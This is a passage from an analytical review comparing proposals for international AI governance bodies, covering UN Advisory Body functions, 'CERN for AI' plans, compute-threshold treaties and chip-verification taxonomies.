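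The evidence for these judgments is thin. Canales and colleagues relied mainly on public sources, such as press reports, academic papers, court cases and other groups' publications, and interviewed a few experts. They say the study is not a full human rights impact assessment and urge the UN to carry one out before it founds any new body. The study gives no scores, so a slight harm can look as important as a serious one. For example, it lists fears about the safety of CERN's particle accelerator, although the court cases over it failed. The study is more useful for finding design flaws than for ranking the mechanisms.

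### The IAEA as a test of the rule

Canales and colleagues recognize that several mechanisms have a strong second function, and their method includes recording it where relevant. The table, however, lists only the first function, so it omits the IAEA's second one.

Accountability is a sensible label for the IAEA's inspections, but not for its help with civilian nuclear technology. Canales and colleagues call the IAEA a good model for providing access to AI, because countries must follow its standards to benefit from its knowledge and training. They are much more critical of it as a watchdog, saying that it can set standards for nuclear power but not enforce them, and that it reacted too slowly to the Fukushima disaster. So they praise the agency mainly for a function that the table does not give it. Their criticism of its enforcement concerns nuclear safety more than safeguards against weapons,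 where its powers are stronger.

The single label also hides a tension in their advice. They warn that promoting a technology and policing it may be contradictory tasks for one body, but the conditional access they admire depends on linking those tasks. Two separate organizations could also make access conditional if one withheld help whenever the other reported a violation, though this would take close coordination.

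The labels were meant to let the researchers compare mechanisms that do the same job. Gavi is the only mechanism labelled "access", so they had nothing to compare it with. Adding the IAEA, which attaches conditions to access, would have allowed a comparison with Gavi, which largely gives access freely.

Similarly, the table lists the Financial Stability Board under risk monitoring, but the recommendations treat it as a model for coordination. Giving it and the IAEA a second label would raise coordination from four to five and access from one to two. Also counting CERN and the biology laboratory under access, since both offer lessons about it, would bring that total to four. Accountability would still be the largest category, with seven, but access would no longer be the smallest.

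### Four functions instead of seven

Canales and colleagues also reorganized the Advisory Body's list, merging functions that overlap and dividing the sixth:

| New function | The Advisory Body's functions | When to start |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment and risk monitoring | 1 and the monitoring part of 6 | First |
| Coordination of legal and technical standards, grounded in human rights | 2 and 3 | First |
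| Access to knowledge, data and infrastructure | 4 and 5 | Later |
| Accountability, including rapid response, enforcement and remedies | 7 and the response part of 6 | Later |

The human rights group merges the fourth and fifth functions because both help countries obtain AI, one through rules and the other through data, computing power and skilled people. It splits the sixth because an organization can collect information about emergencies well before governments agree on who may respond and how. The split is useful because collecting information mainly requires expertise, while responding requires authority.

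Canales and colleagues advise starting with research, risk monitoring and coordination. They argue that efforts to assess AI's global risks are fragmented and that the UN is good at bringing people together, exchanging information and building agreement. They consider the other functions no less urgent but say these need more consensus. Access should wait until there are standards and a way to monitor risks, because transferring AI technology without them could damage privacy and other rights. Countries with little access to AI might reply that waiting also harms them. Canales and colleagues do not estimate that harm or say how much monitoring would be enough.

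Human rights groups put accountability last because they think a weak accountability body achieves little. In the Universal Periodic Review, for example, UN members examine one another's human rights records, but a government can ignore the recommendations. Canales and colleagues conclude that an effective mechanism needs agreed norms, a process for reviewing compliance, penalties, and redress for people who suffer harm. Each of these would take time to negotiate.

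Canales and colleagues also want scientific assessment done by a panel that gathers evidence widely and states where experts disagree, as the UK AI Safety Institute had promised to do. They prefer this to the IPCC's approach, in which governments adopt reports by consensus and so have a chance to keep out inconvenient evidence. They still kept "building scientific consensus" in the name of their first function.

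### What the final report kept and changed

Before publishing its final report in September 2024, the Advisory Body held 18 meetings on particular subjects with more than 500 experts and received over 250 written submissions. The feedback largely confirmed the seven functions. The members reprinted the pyramid almost unchanged in the final report and did not adopt the four-part version.

The UN advisory body's final report no longer uses the functions to organize its proposals. Its seven recommendations do not match the functions one to one. A scientific panel corresponds to the first function, a twice-yearly policy dialogue mainly to the second, and an exchange for AI standards to the third. A network of training centers, a global fund, and a framework for AI training data serve the fourth and fifth functions. The data framework responds to a common request in the consultations. The last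 recommendation is a small UN office to support the rest.

The recommendations barely cover the hardest functions. They keep little of the sixth beyond the voluntary sharing of information about serious incidents at the dialogue, and none of them would create a body for the seventh. Some organizations had asked for an institution with "muscle and teeth", but the members heard that treaty obligations would have to come first, and they thought governments had little interest in an expensive new organization. They therefore considered what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

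This agrees with Canales and colleagues about starting with science and coordination and leaving enforcement for later. The two differ on access, which the Advisory Body wanted to begin improving at once. They also judge some precedents differently. The Advisory Body draws four lessons from older institutions:

- The IPCC shows the value of a shared scientific understanding.
- ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force show how to create standards that countries follow.
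- The Financial Stability Board and the IAEA show how to monitor severe risks.
- CERN and the IAEA show how to widen access to research and technology.

The IAEA appears twice, which avoids the problem with a single label. The Advisory Body calls the task force a useful template, partly because countries and companies that ignore its recommendations damage their reputations. Canales and colleagues reject that template, partly because the same pressure leads banks to drop risky customers. The Advisory Body also describes the Financial Stability Board as inclusive, while Canales and colleagues complain that its participants come mostly from richer countries. Reviewers can therefore judge the same precedent differently depending on whether they ask if it works or whom it harms.

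The members suggest that governments reconsider creating an agency if AI systems might become impossible to control, if systems appear that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, or if there are signs of "superintelligence". The agency could then set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, verify compliance, coordinate emergency responses and promote peaceful uses. The members admit that a response might come too late if governments wait for a threat to emerge, so they want the scientific panel to watch for threats. Loss of control is no longer a remote condition, since it was the subject of the panel's first brief.

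### Why consultation produces a different list

A literature survey can include an idea that has only one author behind it. Dewey's research monopoly counts as a proposal even if no government would accept it. The Advisory Body needed broad agreement among its members, who describe the final report as a majority consensus, so ideas that many of them disliked or thought hopeless had little chance of becoming recommendations. The need for agreement probably also explains some of the broad wording. The seventh function combines writing norms, which governments often do, with securing compliance, which they often resist, so people who want only the norms can still support it.

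Maas and Villalobos looked for new bodies, whereas the Advisory Body's terms of reference required it to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect existing UN structures. Its list is therefore likely to favor functions that link or support other institutions.

Consultation can reveal what governments are willing to pay for, which academic papers rarely do, but its results depend on who takes part. The organizers of a survey on AI risks first invited people from the networks of the Advisory Body and the UN's technology office, then sought more people from less represented regions. Half of the 348 respondents were nationals of the UN's "Western European and Others" group, which contains 29 countries. Consultation and academic literature are also not independent of each other. The Advisory Body used academic research to draw up its functions, and Canales and colleagues took some of their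 precedents from papers such as Ho and colleagues' *International Institutions for Advanced AI*.

Later negotiations between governments narrowed the list further. UN members agreed to create the panel and the dialogue in September 2024, as part of a wider agreement, the Global Digital Compact. Settling their terms then took several months of talks in New York, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). The resulting resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets up only these two bodies, which perform the two softest functions in the pyramid. The panel synthesizes existing research every year and presents its reports to the dialogue and the General Assembly, according to Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN reaches AI consensus*.

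The two civil society groups have continued to press for coordination. In February 2025 they made joint recommendations on how to set up both bodies (Global Partners Digital, *GPD and ECNL share recommendations on set-up of new UN AI Initiatives*, 2025). In May 2026 they were members of the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), which wanted the first dialogue to make AI governance more coherent and base it on international law. Although the two groups had advised in 2024 that access should wait, the dialogue also covered training and access to AI, according to Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*.

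Starting with the softest functions makes agreement easier, but it may not lead to anything firmer. The Global Network Initiative complains in *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* that most AI governance processes, including the dialogue, remain stuck on "awareness-raising and hand-wringing". Governments will have a chance to go further at the end of 2027, when the General Assembly reviews the Compact and has the panel's reports and the dialogue's summaries to consider.

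## Surveys of a single kind of proposal: joint research projects and treaties

Maas and Villalobos covered every kind of institution, so most proposals in their review got only a sentence or two. Other authors have compared versions of a single kind of proposal more closely, either joint research projects, usually called "CERN for AI", or agreements to restrict dangerous AI development. These roughly match joint research and enforcement, the two largest roles in *International AI Institutions*.

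### One label for many laboratories

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly suggested a "CERN for AI" at a Geneva summit in 2017, according to GCSP, a security policy center in the city. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) compares the idea with two other plans for European AI laboratories, ELLIS and CLAIRE. Those two plans were open letters, while Marcus proposed his alone. He wanted a project on CERN's scale because it could share its results globally, bring together scientists from many disciplines and pay for ambitious basic research.

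The label has since become popular. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use it. People use it to mean a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, a safety institute that tests models, a way to keep Europe competitive in computing power, or a joint project to build frontier AI. A catalogue based on a name can include existing projects, which Maas and Villalobos's inclusion rule excludes, but it would miss a joint project that does not use the name, such as Dewey's research monopoly.

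GCSP separates the purpose of such a body from its form and from which countries may join. The body could pool resources to train frontier AI, develop socially useful applications, or do basic research, including safety research. It could be a central facility, a distributed network or a shared fund.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out a blueprint for a mainly European institution. The institution would try to build general-purpose AI that people can trust, at a cost of €30–35 billion over three years. It would follow the model of ARPA, the American defense research agency, which gives its program managers wide freedom to fund risky ideas. Legally, it would be a joint undertaking, a partnership that the EU sets up to run a research program.

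In an earlier report, the Centre for Future Generations argues that making frontier AI reliable is an unsolved scientific problem, and that the EU cannot count on foreign companies or on regulation to solve it. The institution would therefore pursue several lines of research at once. Pursuing several lines at once partly answers Kaushik and Korda's doubts about large government projects.

The plan also has an economic purpose. It responds to Mario Draghi's report on Europe's weaknesses in technology, such as scattered investment and a lack of venture capital. The two purposes could conflict, since publishing everything would help other researchers make AI trustworthy but would help Europe's competitors too.

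Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, discusses a different idea under the same label, a coalition that would coordinate AI safety research between countries. CERN appeals as a model here because of its history. Scientists such as Niels Bohr lobbied for a shared laboratory to rebuild European science after the Second World War, and governments founded it in 1954 under the auspices of UNESCO. The hope is that AI safety researchers could likewise cooperate with little political interference. That would be difficult for an institution meant to make Europe less dependent on American companies.

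Others have more ambitious plans for frontier AI. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, wants countries and companies to merge their frontier efforts into a single civilian project that is secure, safe and transparent. According to the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI*, Belfield's early plans also used the CERN label for a project that would centralize the training of frontier models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* is aimed at "bridge powers", countries that would otherwise depend on the two leading AI powers. It cites both CERN and Airbus as precedents, and the Airbus comparison suggests a more commercial body than CERN.

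Two further versions are mainly about sharing equipment. CLAIRE, the research network behind *CERN for AI*, has called since 2018 for publicly owned and operated AI infrastructure. The other, ICAIN, is an existing network that Switzerland launched. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes how ICAIN's partners pool computing power, data and talent.

| Version | Main purpose | Form | Participants |
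|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Basic research with shared results | One very large collaboration | Scientists from many countries |
| CLAIRE | AI infrastructure in public ownership | Publicly run facilities | Europe |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | Trustworthy general-purpose AI and a stronger European industry | Central institution | Mainly the EU |
| Chatham House | Safety research | International coalition | Countries willing to cooperate |
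| Brundage | Safe development of frontier AI | Single merged project | Countries and companies |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Advanced AI under members' own control | Multinational partnership | "Bridge powers" |
| ICAIN | Projects that use pooled resources | Decentralized network | Partners around the world |

Maas and Villalobos would probably classify most of these as joint research, but ICAIN fits at least as well under distributing access. As with Stix's megaproject, it is unclear whether the European plans count as international, because the bodies they propose are regional. Brundage's project would leave few rivals outside it, which makes it similar to the monopolies that Dewey and Miotti propose.

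Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, divide proposals for a "CERN for AI" by technical objective. One kind would provide computing power to any large AI research project. A second would train frontier models, a third would apply AI to public goods such as clean energy and medicine, and a fourth would study how to understand and control AI systems. They note that CERN, the International Space Station and ITER all had fixed costs too high for a university and even for some countries. High fixed costs are a good reason to share a supercomputer, but a weaker reason to share safety research that needs little computing power.

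Their scheme also separates proposals that Maas and Villalobos group together. LAION's shared supercomputer belongs to the first kind, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) to the second, Kemp and colleagues' UN AI Research Organization mainly to the third, and Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project to the fourth. The difference matters for security because a frontier laboratory would have to protect its dangerous models from theft, while a computing center need not own any. But the scheme has no obvious place for the research institute that Zhang and others propose, which would study AI's governance and economic effects as well as the technology.

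### How much like CERN?

Some researchers object that few of these projects resemble CERN at all. Board members of CAIRNE, as the CLAIRE network now calls itself, make this complaint about the European Commission's initiatives in *The European Commission is playing with words*, an article for the news service Science|Business. They name six attributes behind CERN's success, among them:

- an international treaty, which gives it legitimacy and stable finances
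- independence from industry, from any single country and from bodies such as the Commission, with only public money
- a governing council to which each member country sends one scientific and one political delegate.

By this test, the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint would not qualify either, because a joint undertaking rests on EU law instead of its own treaty, and the Commission normally takes part in running it. Brundage's project would fail on independence from industry, because companies would be partners. The label gives governments little idea of what they would be joining, but these may still be good designs. A treaty takes years to negotiate, and the leading AI companies have expertise that a purely public laboratory would lack.

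Wright reached a similar conclusion in a project for an AI governance course in late 2023. Some of the proposals were vague, and it was unclear whether they relied on the same mechanism and whether they aimed to make AI safer or more capable. Wright warned that the comparison could give people a false sense that they know how to build such an organization. That same autumn, Maas and Villalobos also found that most proposals were vague.

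### What recent proposals for agreements have in common

In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (March 2025), Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten review proposals from 2023 onward that deal with the misuse or malfunction of advanced general-purpose AI, including a loss of human control. They leave out AI's effects on jobs, the environment and global inequality because the proposals do not directly address these effects.

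Their introduction cites eleven works as examples of the proposals but does not explain how they searched for these works. The selection is broader than the word "agreements" suggests. One work, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that AI developers coordinate pauses among themselves. Two others, including one by the Carnegie Endowment, argue for strengthening existing institutions.

Scholefield and colleagues discuss the proposals part by part, beginning with risk thresholds. Most proposals restrict any AI model whose training takes more than a set number of operations, because more computation tends to produce a more capable model and because chips are easier to detect and count than software. Some add a second limit, above which only an international laboratory may work, and a few add a third, above which nobody may work.

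| Proposal | Where restrictions begin | Where only an international laboratory may continue | Where everyone must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 operations | 10^24 | None given |
| Bilge | 10^23 | 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 | None given | None given |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | None given | None given |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | None given | Above a "tolerable" level of risk | Above an "unacceptable" level, until adequate safeguards exist |

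The highest initial limit, PauseAI's, is 10,000 times the lowest and matches the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Under the proposals, the limits would be revised as algorithms improve. Miotti and Wasil want a meeting in Geneva at least once a year to revise them, while Heim and Koessler think limits may need revision every couple of months.

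PauseAI's proposal also covers models likely to be more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Every frontier model passed that level long ago. A limit based on computation can become outdated by missing dangerous systems, and a limit tied to one model's abilities can become outdated just as easily by covering more and more systems.

Most proposals require tests of models above the threshold, and many require protection against theft. Some researchers would also have auditors examine how the company manages risk. Scholefield and colleagues compare these audits with the IAEA's visits to nuclear facilities, where its staff review documents and interview employees about their attitudes to safety.

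The sharpest disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause. Miotti and Wasil would make developers show that a model is safe, as companies in other high-risk industries must. They admit that developers cannot yet fully explain how their systems reach conclusions. The choice matters most when the evidence is unclear, because development would then continue under Righetti's approach but stop under Miotti and Wasil's.

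Authors also disagree about the legal form. PauseAI, Bilge, and Miotti and Wasil each propose a treaty that would create a new agency. PauseAI gives priority to bringing in the United States and China, followed by the EU. Villalobos and Maas prefer a framework convention, because many separate treaties could fragment the law. To keep the convention from being too vague, they would list the likely protocols at the start, with dates for negotiating them. Cass-Beggs and colleagues list nine such protocols. Klein and Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, and Roberts and others, expect governments to agree only to voluntary commitments for now.

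The rest of the review covers five processes an agreement would need, from building scientific consensus to providing incentives. The disagreements here are mostly about who should do the work. Fort, for example, wants national AI safety institutes to write standards because they could move faster than established standards bodies, although they might have less legitimacy. Stein and others would let private auditors run routine tests through a model's ordinary interface, but would have public bodies with security clearance run tests that require access to its inner workings.

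Scholefield and colleagues conclude that thresholds based on computation and outside audits of security and company governance have wide support, but they find no settled method for auditing the models themselves. They attribute the dispute over binding and voluntary agreements to different views of what is politically possible. They do not count how many proposals take each position, so "wide support" is a general impression. Support for thresholds does extend beyond campaigners for strict limits, since the EU and the Biden administration both adopted them, but agreeing on where to set a threshold is much harder than agreeing to have one.

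They then recommend their own treaty, under which safety institutes would set the threshold and test models during development. States would pause any project the institutes judged unacceptably risky. Unlike several of the proposals they review, theirs has no exemption for an international laboratory, so it conflicts with plans for a frontier "CERN" that could keep working after everyone else had to stop. They treat joint research mainly as an inducement for states to sign, and consider trade and benefit sharing more promising for that purpose.

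### Sorting the measures inside an agreement

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, give a narrower classification than Barten's earlier one. They divide an agreement into its rules, the institutions that enforce them, and the technical measures that show whether states comply. They classify only the technical measures, and only for agreements that work by controlling AI chips.

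Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under supervision. They divide this into three "sub-problems". Preventing escape from the control regime means that chips already under supervision must not do forbidden work. Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition means that newly made chips must come under supervision. Detecting hidden capacity means that inspectors must find any existing chips that states have not declared.

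They apply the scheme to eight sources. To qualify, a source had to describe concrete measures in substantial detail. They excluded papers that discuss the design of institutions or introduce only one policy. A single source can list up to a hundred policies, so they merged similar ones into 34 categories. For example, visual and infrared satellite images are one category. There is a table for each sub-problem, with the categories as rows and the eight sources as columns. A dot means that a source includes at least one policy of that kind. Counting the dots gives these totals:

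| Sub-problem | Categories | Dots | Share of possible dots | Most common category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing escape | 15 | 56 | 47% | On-site inspectors (7 of 8 sources) |
| Preventing uncontrolled acquisition | 11 | 34 | 39% | Registry of chip locations (7 of 8) |
| Detecting hidden capacity | 8 | 30 | 47% | Satellite surveillance (6 of 8) |

Short-notice inspections and the tracking of chip production also appear in six of the eight. Only the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would gather chips into monitored facilities, yet Koopmanschap and Barten build their own preferred system on this measure.

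Koopmanschap and Barten find that existing proposals concentrate on preventing escape more than on the other two sub-problems. Preventing escape does have the most dots, with 56 against 34 and 30, but it also has the most categories, and the number of categories depends on how finely they divided the policies. Detecting hidden capacity has as high a share of its possible dots as preventing escape, and only uncontrolled acquisition has a lower share. All eight sources include at least one measure against escape and one against uncontrolled acquisition, but two, by Al Ramiah and others and by Aguirre, include none for finding hidden chips.

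The eight sources differ in completeness and are not fully independent. Only four propose whole agreements, while the other four study verification and leave the threshold open. Two have the same lead author, Aaron Scher, and together they supply 50 of the 120 dots and are the only sources for six categories. Koopmanschap and Barten also took their threefold division from the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which unsurprisingly fills more of the tables than any other source.

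The scheme is still an improvement on a list of tools. In their 2025 review, Barten and colleagues grouped verification methods into hardware-based methods, inspections, remote sensing, and customs and financial intelligence. The newer scheme sorts methods by the job they do, so it separates inspections of chip factories from inspections of data centers. A government can then see which jobs a proposal leaves undone, even if it lists many measures.

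### More detail about fewer proposals

All eight sources would probably fall under enforcement in *International AI Institutions*. More than half of the 34 categories are types of monitoring and verification, just one of the mechanisms that Maas and Villalobos list there. Three other categories limit what a chip can physically do, such as a switch that would let an authority disable chips remotely, and these have no clear place on the list.

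Sorting proposals more closely also allows numerical comparisons. Miotti and Wasil's 2023 proposal begins its restrictions at 10^21 operations. *A Narrow Path*, a later plan whose first author is Miotti, requires licenses from 10^25 and forbids training runs above 10^27, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's appendix. A survey by role would show little difference between the two plans, although the later one would leave thousands of times more computation unregulated.

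Each survey omits what the others treat as central. Sastry and colleagues classify MAGIC as a frontier laboratory, while Scholefield and colleagues describe it as the upper level of a treaty. The 2026 taxonomy has no category for it, and a shared laboratory would count as just another facility to inspect.

The rule that excludes papers on institutional design leaves a larger gap. Seven of the eight sources propose on-site inspectors, but the tables do not record who would employ them, choose them or see their reports. Governments that accept the same inspection technique may still refuse inspectors who answer to a rival. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that such institutional questions determine whether feasible measures can work in practice, and leave those questions to later research.

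The treaty surveys also draw on a small group of authors. Barten co-wrote both, both include work by Miotti and by Wasil, and Scholefield and colleagues thank Maas and Villalobos for advice. All of them focus on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, so a kind of institution that governments favor can be nearly absent from their work. China's World AI Cooperation Organization, for example, has no inspectors and would not get a dot in any of the three tables.

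## Where the classifications agree and differ

Surveys of laboratories and treaties can be detailed because they leave out most of the field. Three other lists try to cover the whole field, as Maas and Villalobos did, but divide it differently. Comparing them with the earlier lists shows which of the seven roles other authors also recognize.

### Three more lists

In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment started from functions that recent proposals had in common. They cite five works for these, including the papers by Ho and colleagues and by Maas and Villalobos, and consolidate the functions into four areas:

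- building scientific understanding of what AI can do and what it may lead to
- setting standards and harmonizing regulation, eventually with checks on compliance
- sharing access and benefits, especially with poorer countries
- promoting collective security, which includes deterring dangerous uses, avoiding an arms race and preparing for crises.

Klein and Patrick expect several institutions to serve each area, with different members. On standards, for example, the G7 could treat any UN rules as a minimum and adopt stricter ones for its own members. They also predict that scientific understanding will come first, because it is relatively technical, and that broad agreement on security will be the hardest to reach. The UN's creation of a scientific panel in 2025 fits the first prediction.

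Microsoft worked from existing bodies instead of proposals. Its staff picked institutions that people had cited in the debates of 2023, brought experts on them to a one-day workshop that October, and asked each expert for a chapter. The editors then looked for functions that these institutions perform and that AI also needs. They found four:

- monitoring and managing global risks, as the IAEA and the Financial Stability Board do
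- setting standards and helping countries apply them, as ICAO, the IAEA and three financial bodies do
- building scientific consensus, as the IPCC does
- widening access to resources, as CERN and the IAEA do.

The company has a commercial interest in the second function, because consistent rules make it easier to sell AI in many countries. This interest is no reason to reject the function, which appears in every other list.

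The Future of Life Institute's seven "building blocks" are red lines, safety standards, technical cooperation, emergency response, benefit sharing, compliance mechanisms and institutional arrangements. The institute took them from three comparative studies, including Maas and Villalobos's review. Villalobos leads the institute's work on multilateral governance and is the contact for the project.

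The review also has seven roles, but these are kinds of bodies, whereas the building blocks are parts of an international regime. One block, red lines, consists of practices that states would prohibit, such as letting AI systems replicate themselves or help people develop weapons. Institutional arrangements, the subject of the entire review, are a single block. The institute also compared existing initiatives with the blocks and found none that covered emergency response or compliance mechanisms.

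### The seven roles against five other lists

The table below compares each role with the nearest category in five other lists. "Matched" means one category covers roughly the same role, "split" means two categories share it, and "merged" means a broader category includes it. These labels are judgments, and a few could reasonably be different. For the study of 17 mechanisms, the table uses the five functions by which Canales and colleagues sorted existing bodies. The exception is emergency response, for which the table uses their later advice because it is clearer.

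| Role in the review | Ho's eight functions | The UN body's seven functions | The 17-mechanism study | Carnegie's four areas | The seven building blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Matched: consensus on opportunities and risks | Matched: assessing AI's direction | Merged: risk monitoring | Matched: scientific understanding | Merged: technical cooperation |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Merged: setting norms and standards | Merged: compatible governance | Merged: coordination | Merged: standards and regulation | Merged: safety standards |
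| Coordination of policy and regulation | Split: setting standards, supporting implementation | Split: compatible governance, safety standards | Split: coordination, accountability | Merged: standards and regulation | Merged: safety standards |
| Enforcement | Split: monitoring compliance, controlling inputs | Matched: compliance and accountability | Merged: accountability | Split: standards and regulation, collective security | Split: red lines, compliance mechanisms |
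| Stabilization and emergency response | Missing | Matched: monitoring, reporting and response | Split: risk monitoring, accountability | Merged: collective security | Matched: emergency response |
| Joint research | Split: safety research, developing frontier AI | Merged: talent, computing power and data | Matched: research development | Split: scientific understanding, access and benefits | Merged: technical cooperation |
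| Distribution of benefits and access | Matched: distributing access | Split: economic and social benefit; talent, computing power and data | Matched: access | Matched: access and benefits | Matched: benefit sharing |

Only 11 of the 35 comparisons are matches. Four of those matches are for distribution of benefits, although only four of the 48 entries in the review's table of proposals fall under that function. Authors have evidently proposed few bodies to share AI's benefits, but surveys nearly always list this as a separate function.

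Political consensus-building has no separate category in the other lists, which combine it with writing standards or aligning rules. This is probably because they describe the work to be done rather than the places to do it. A forum where governments negotiate is easy to recognize as an institution, but negotiating norms is hard to separate from setting them when both are treated as functions.

The less detailed lists agree more closely. In early 2024, Klein and Patrick at Carnegie, Microsoft's editors, and Canales and colleagues in their advice to the UN each settled on four functions. All three lists include science, standards and access. The fourth function is security for Klein and Patrick, global risk for Microsoft, and accountability for the human rights groups, who include remedies for people whom AI has harmed. Each group probably chose the version closest to its usual work. The choice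 affects which measures fit each list, since export controls on chips belong naturally under security and a right to compensation under accountability.

### Emergency response

*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho and colleagues, is the only paper in the table with no category for emergencies. It discusses accidents and misuse at length, but most of its safety functions are meant to prevent harm rather than respond to it.

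Their choice of precedents may help explain the gap, since none of the main ones is chiefly an emergency organization. Maas and Villalobos, the UN advisory body, Canales and colleagues, Klein and Patrick, and Microsoft all use the Financial Stability Board as a precedent, and all make some provision for warning of a crisis. But some of them may have looked for a body like the Board because they already wanted early warning.

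Klein and Patrick put crisis response under collective security, together with inspections and export controls. They think crisis response may be easier to achieve in the short term than other security measures. That is an argument for giving it its own category, because grouping all security measures together makes them all look as difficult as the hardest one. For example, a government that refuses to let inspectors into its data centers might still agree to report accidents.

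Their precedents also show how much emergency work can vary. The World Health Organization maintains a network of more than 250 technical institutions that helps respond to outbreaks. Planetary defense mostly consists of watching for asteroids that might hit the Earth, which may never happen. Astronomers believe there are up to 1,000 nearby objects more than a kilometer wide, and have found 95% of them. Klein and Patrick suggest similar cooperation for existential risk from AI. The comparison supports funding monitoring even when the danger is improbable, but astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path years ahead, and nobody can make a comparable prediction about an AI system.

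Canales and colleagues add emergency response in their revised list, as none of their five original functions covers it. Their example of a global body that acted quickly is ICAO during the COVID-19 pandemic. But they had labelled ICAO an accountability mechanism, so a reader using the labels to find bodies that respond to emergencies would miss it.

The UN body and the Future of Life Institute have the categories closest to the review's role. The institute justifies its category by citing cyberattacks on essential infrastructure and the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction, both of which could harm several countries at once. These are good reasons to keep the category, even though the review found only two proposals for it. Dropping roles with few proposals would have hidden a gap that the institute also found in existing initiatives.

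### Scientific consensus and joint research

The classifications differ most on where to put CERN. In *International AI Institutions* it is a precedent for joint research, and Canales and colleagues also list it under research development. Microsoft lists it under access, because CERN gives scientists shared equipment that their own countries might not be able to afford. Klein and Patrick mention it in two areas. Under scientific understanding, they say experts should first assess whether existing research leaves gaps for a joint institution to fill. Under benefits, they suggest research partnerships between richer and poorer countries.

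The IPCC is easier to classify, but it does not always have its own category. Canales and colleagues put it under risk monitoring. For scientific assessment, however, they partly prefer CERN as a model, because its scientists can share knowledge without governments having to approve a common conclusion. So although their table lists research and assessment as separate functions, their advice treats them as closely related.

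The Future of Life Institute groups research and assessment together under technical cooperation, which also covers training, AI for good causes, and developing technical methods for verifying agreements. This is convenient for someone drafting a treaty, because research and assessment need many of the same experts and often the same access to companies' models, so one chapter could provide for both.

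The combination is less helpful to someone designing an institution. An assessment panel reviews existing research, so it needs credibility and a modest budget. A joint laboratory does new research, and may need expensive computing power and protection against theft. Rival governments can more easily share a panel than a laboratory, because a published report reveals fewer secrets than a frontier model. The creation of the UN's panel is therefore weak evidence that governments would agree to do research together.

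A joint laboratory can also be classified with restrictions. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would reserve very high-risk AI for an international laboratory, and they put this rule in a protocol on safety and security. That would make the laboratory part of a licensing system, which has little to do with building scientific consensus. The review's separate role for joint research therefore seems worth keeping, although it still needs a note on which laboratories would have a monopoly.

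### Can designers copy a precedent?

Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis object to relying on a single precedent. In *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, they examine the four precedents that were most popular in 2023:

- The IAEA has proven methods of verification, and AI chips can be tracked somewhat like uranium. But AI systems are opaque, and the agency deals with states while companies build most advanced AI.
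- CERN could bring safety researchers together, but it is a scientific project and not a way of governing anyone.
- ICAO harmonizes standards while respecting national sovereignty, but an equivalent for AI would need a treaty that today's rivalries make unlikely.
- The IPCC can produce credible advice, but cannot make anyone follow it.

They also find that speed is a problem for all four institutions. The IAEA and ICAO could not keep pace with AI, centralizing research as CERN does might slow it down, and the IPCC's findings take time to affect policy. They recommend combining lessons from several bodies, and want the UN to concentrate on norms and consensus while its technical expertise grows.

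This is a convincing argument against copying a whole institution, but few authors want to do that. Maas and Villalobos also advise designers to borrow the best features of several models. In MAGIC, their later proposal with Miotti, Hausenloy and Dennis add a worldwide limit on training runs, which CERN lacks as a model for governance. The limit resolves one of their objections to the CERN model but makes another worse, because countries would be harder to persuade.

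Klein and Patrick go further by asking what conditions allowed each precedent to work. The nuclear bargain on access, for example, depended on the United States and the Soviet Union both wanting to limit the spread of weapons. A country that wanted civilian nuclear technology had no other supplier, so it had to accept strict conditions. If the United States attached similar conditions to AI, a country could turn to China. An AI institution could therefore copy the IAEA's rules and still lack the circumstances that led countries to accept them.

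The same approach can show that a weakness is fixable. Klein and Patrick note that the IPCC takes six or seven years to complete each round of assessments, because thousands of scientists contribute and governments approve the results. A panel on AI can use shorter reports and fewer reviewers, as the UN's panel has shown. Such a panel is somewhat less thorough, but it is still recognizably the same kind of body as the IPCC.

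### Functions or analogies?

Microsoft's editors conclude that functions matter more than finding the best analogy. Their evidence supports this, since the IAEA appears under three of their four functions. Starting with functions also leaves open whether to found a new body. Brookings, which prefers a decentralized network, also focuses on whether institutions fulfil the necessary functions.

The Bennett School (2026), at the University of Cambridge, applies a similar idea to regional rules and finds that different approaches can have similar results. To reduce bias in AI, the EU relies on legal compliance, while the Southeast Asian countries in ASEAN use voluntary standards and notices to users. This supports judging rules by what they do, but the results may differ when a company refuses to cooperate, because the EU can penalize the company and a voluntary standard can't be enforced that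 way.

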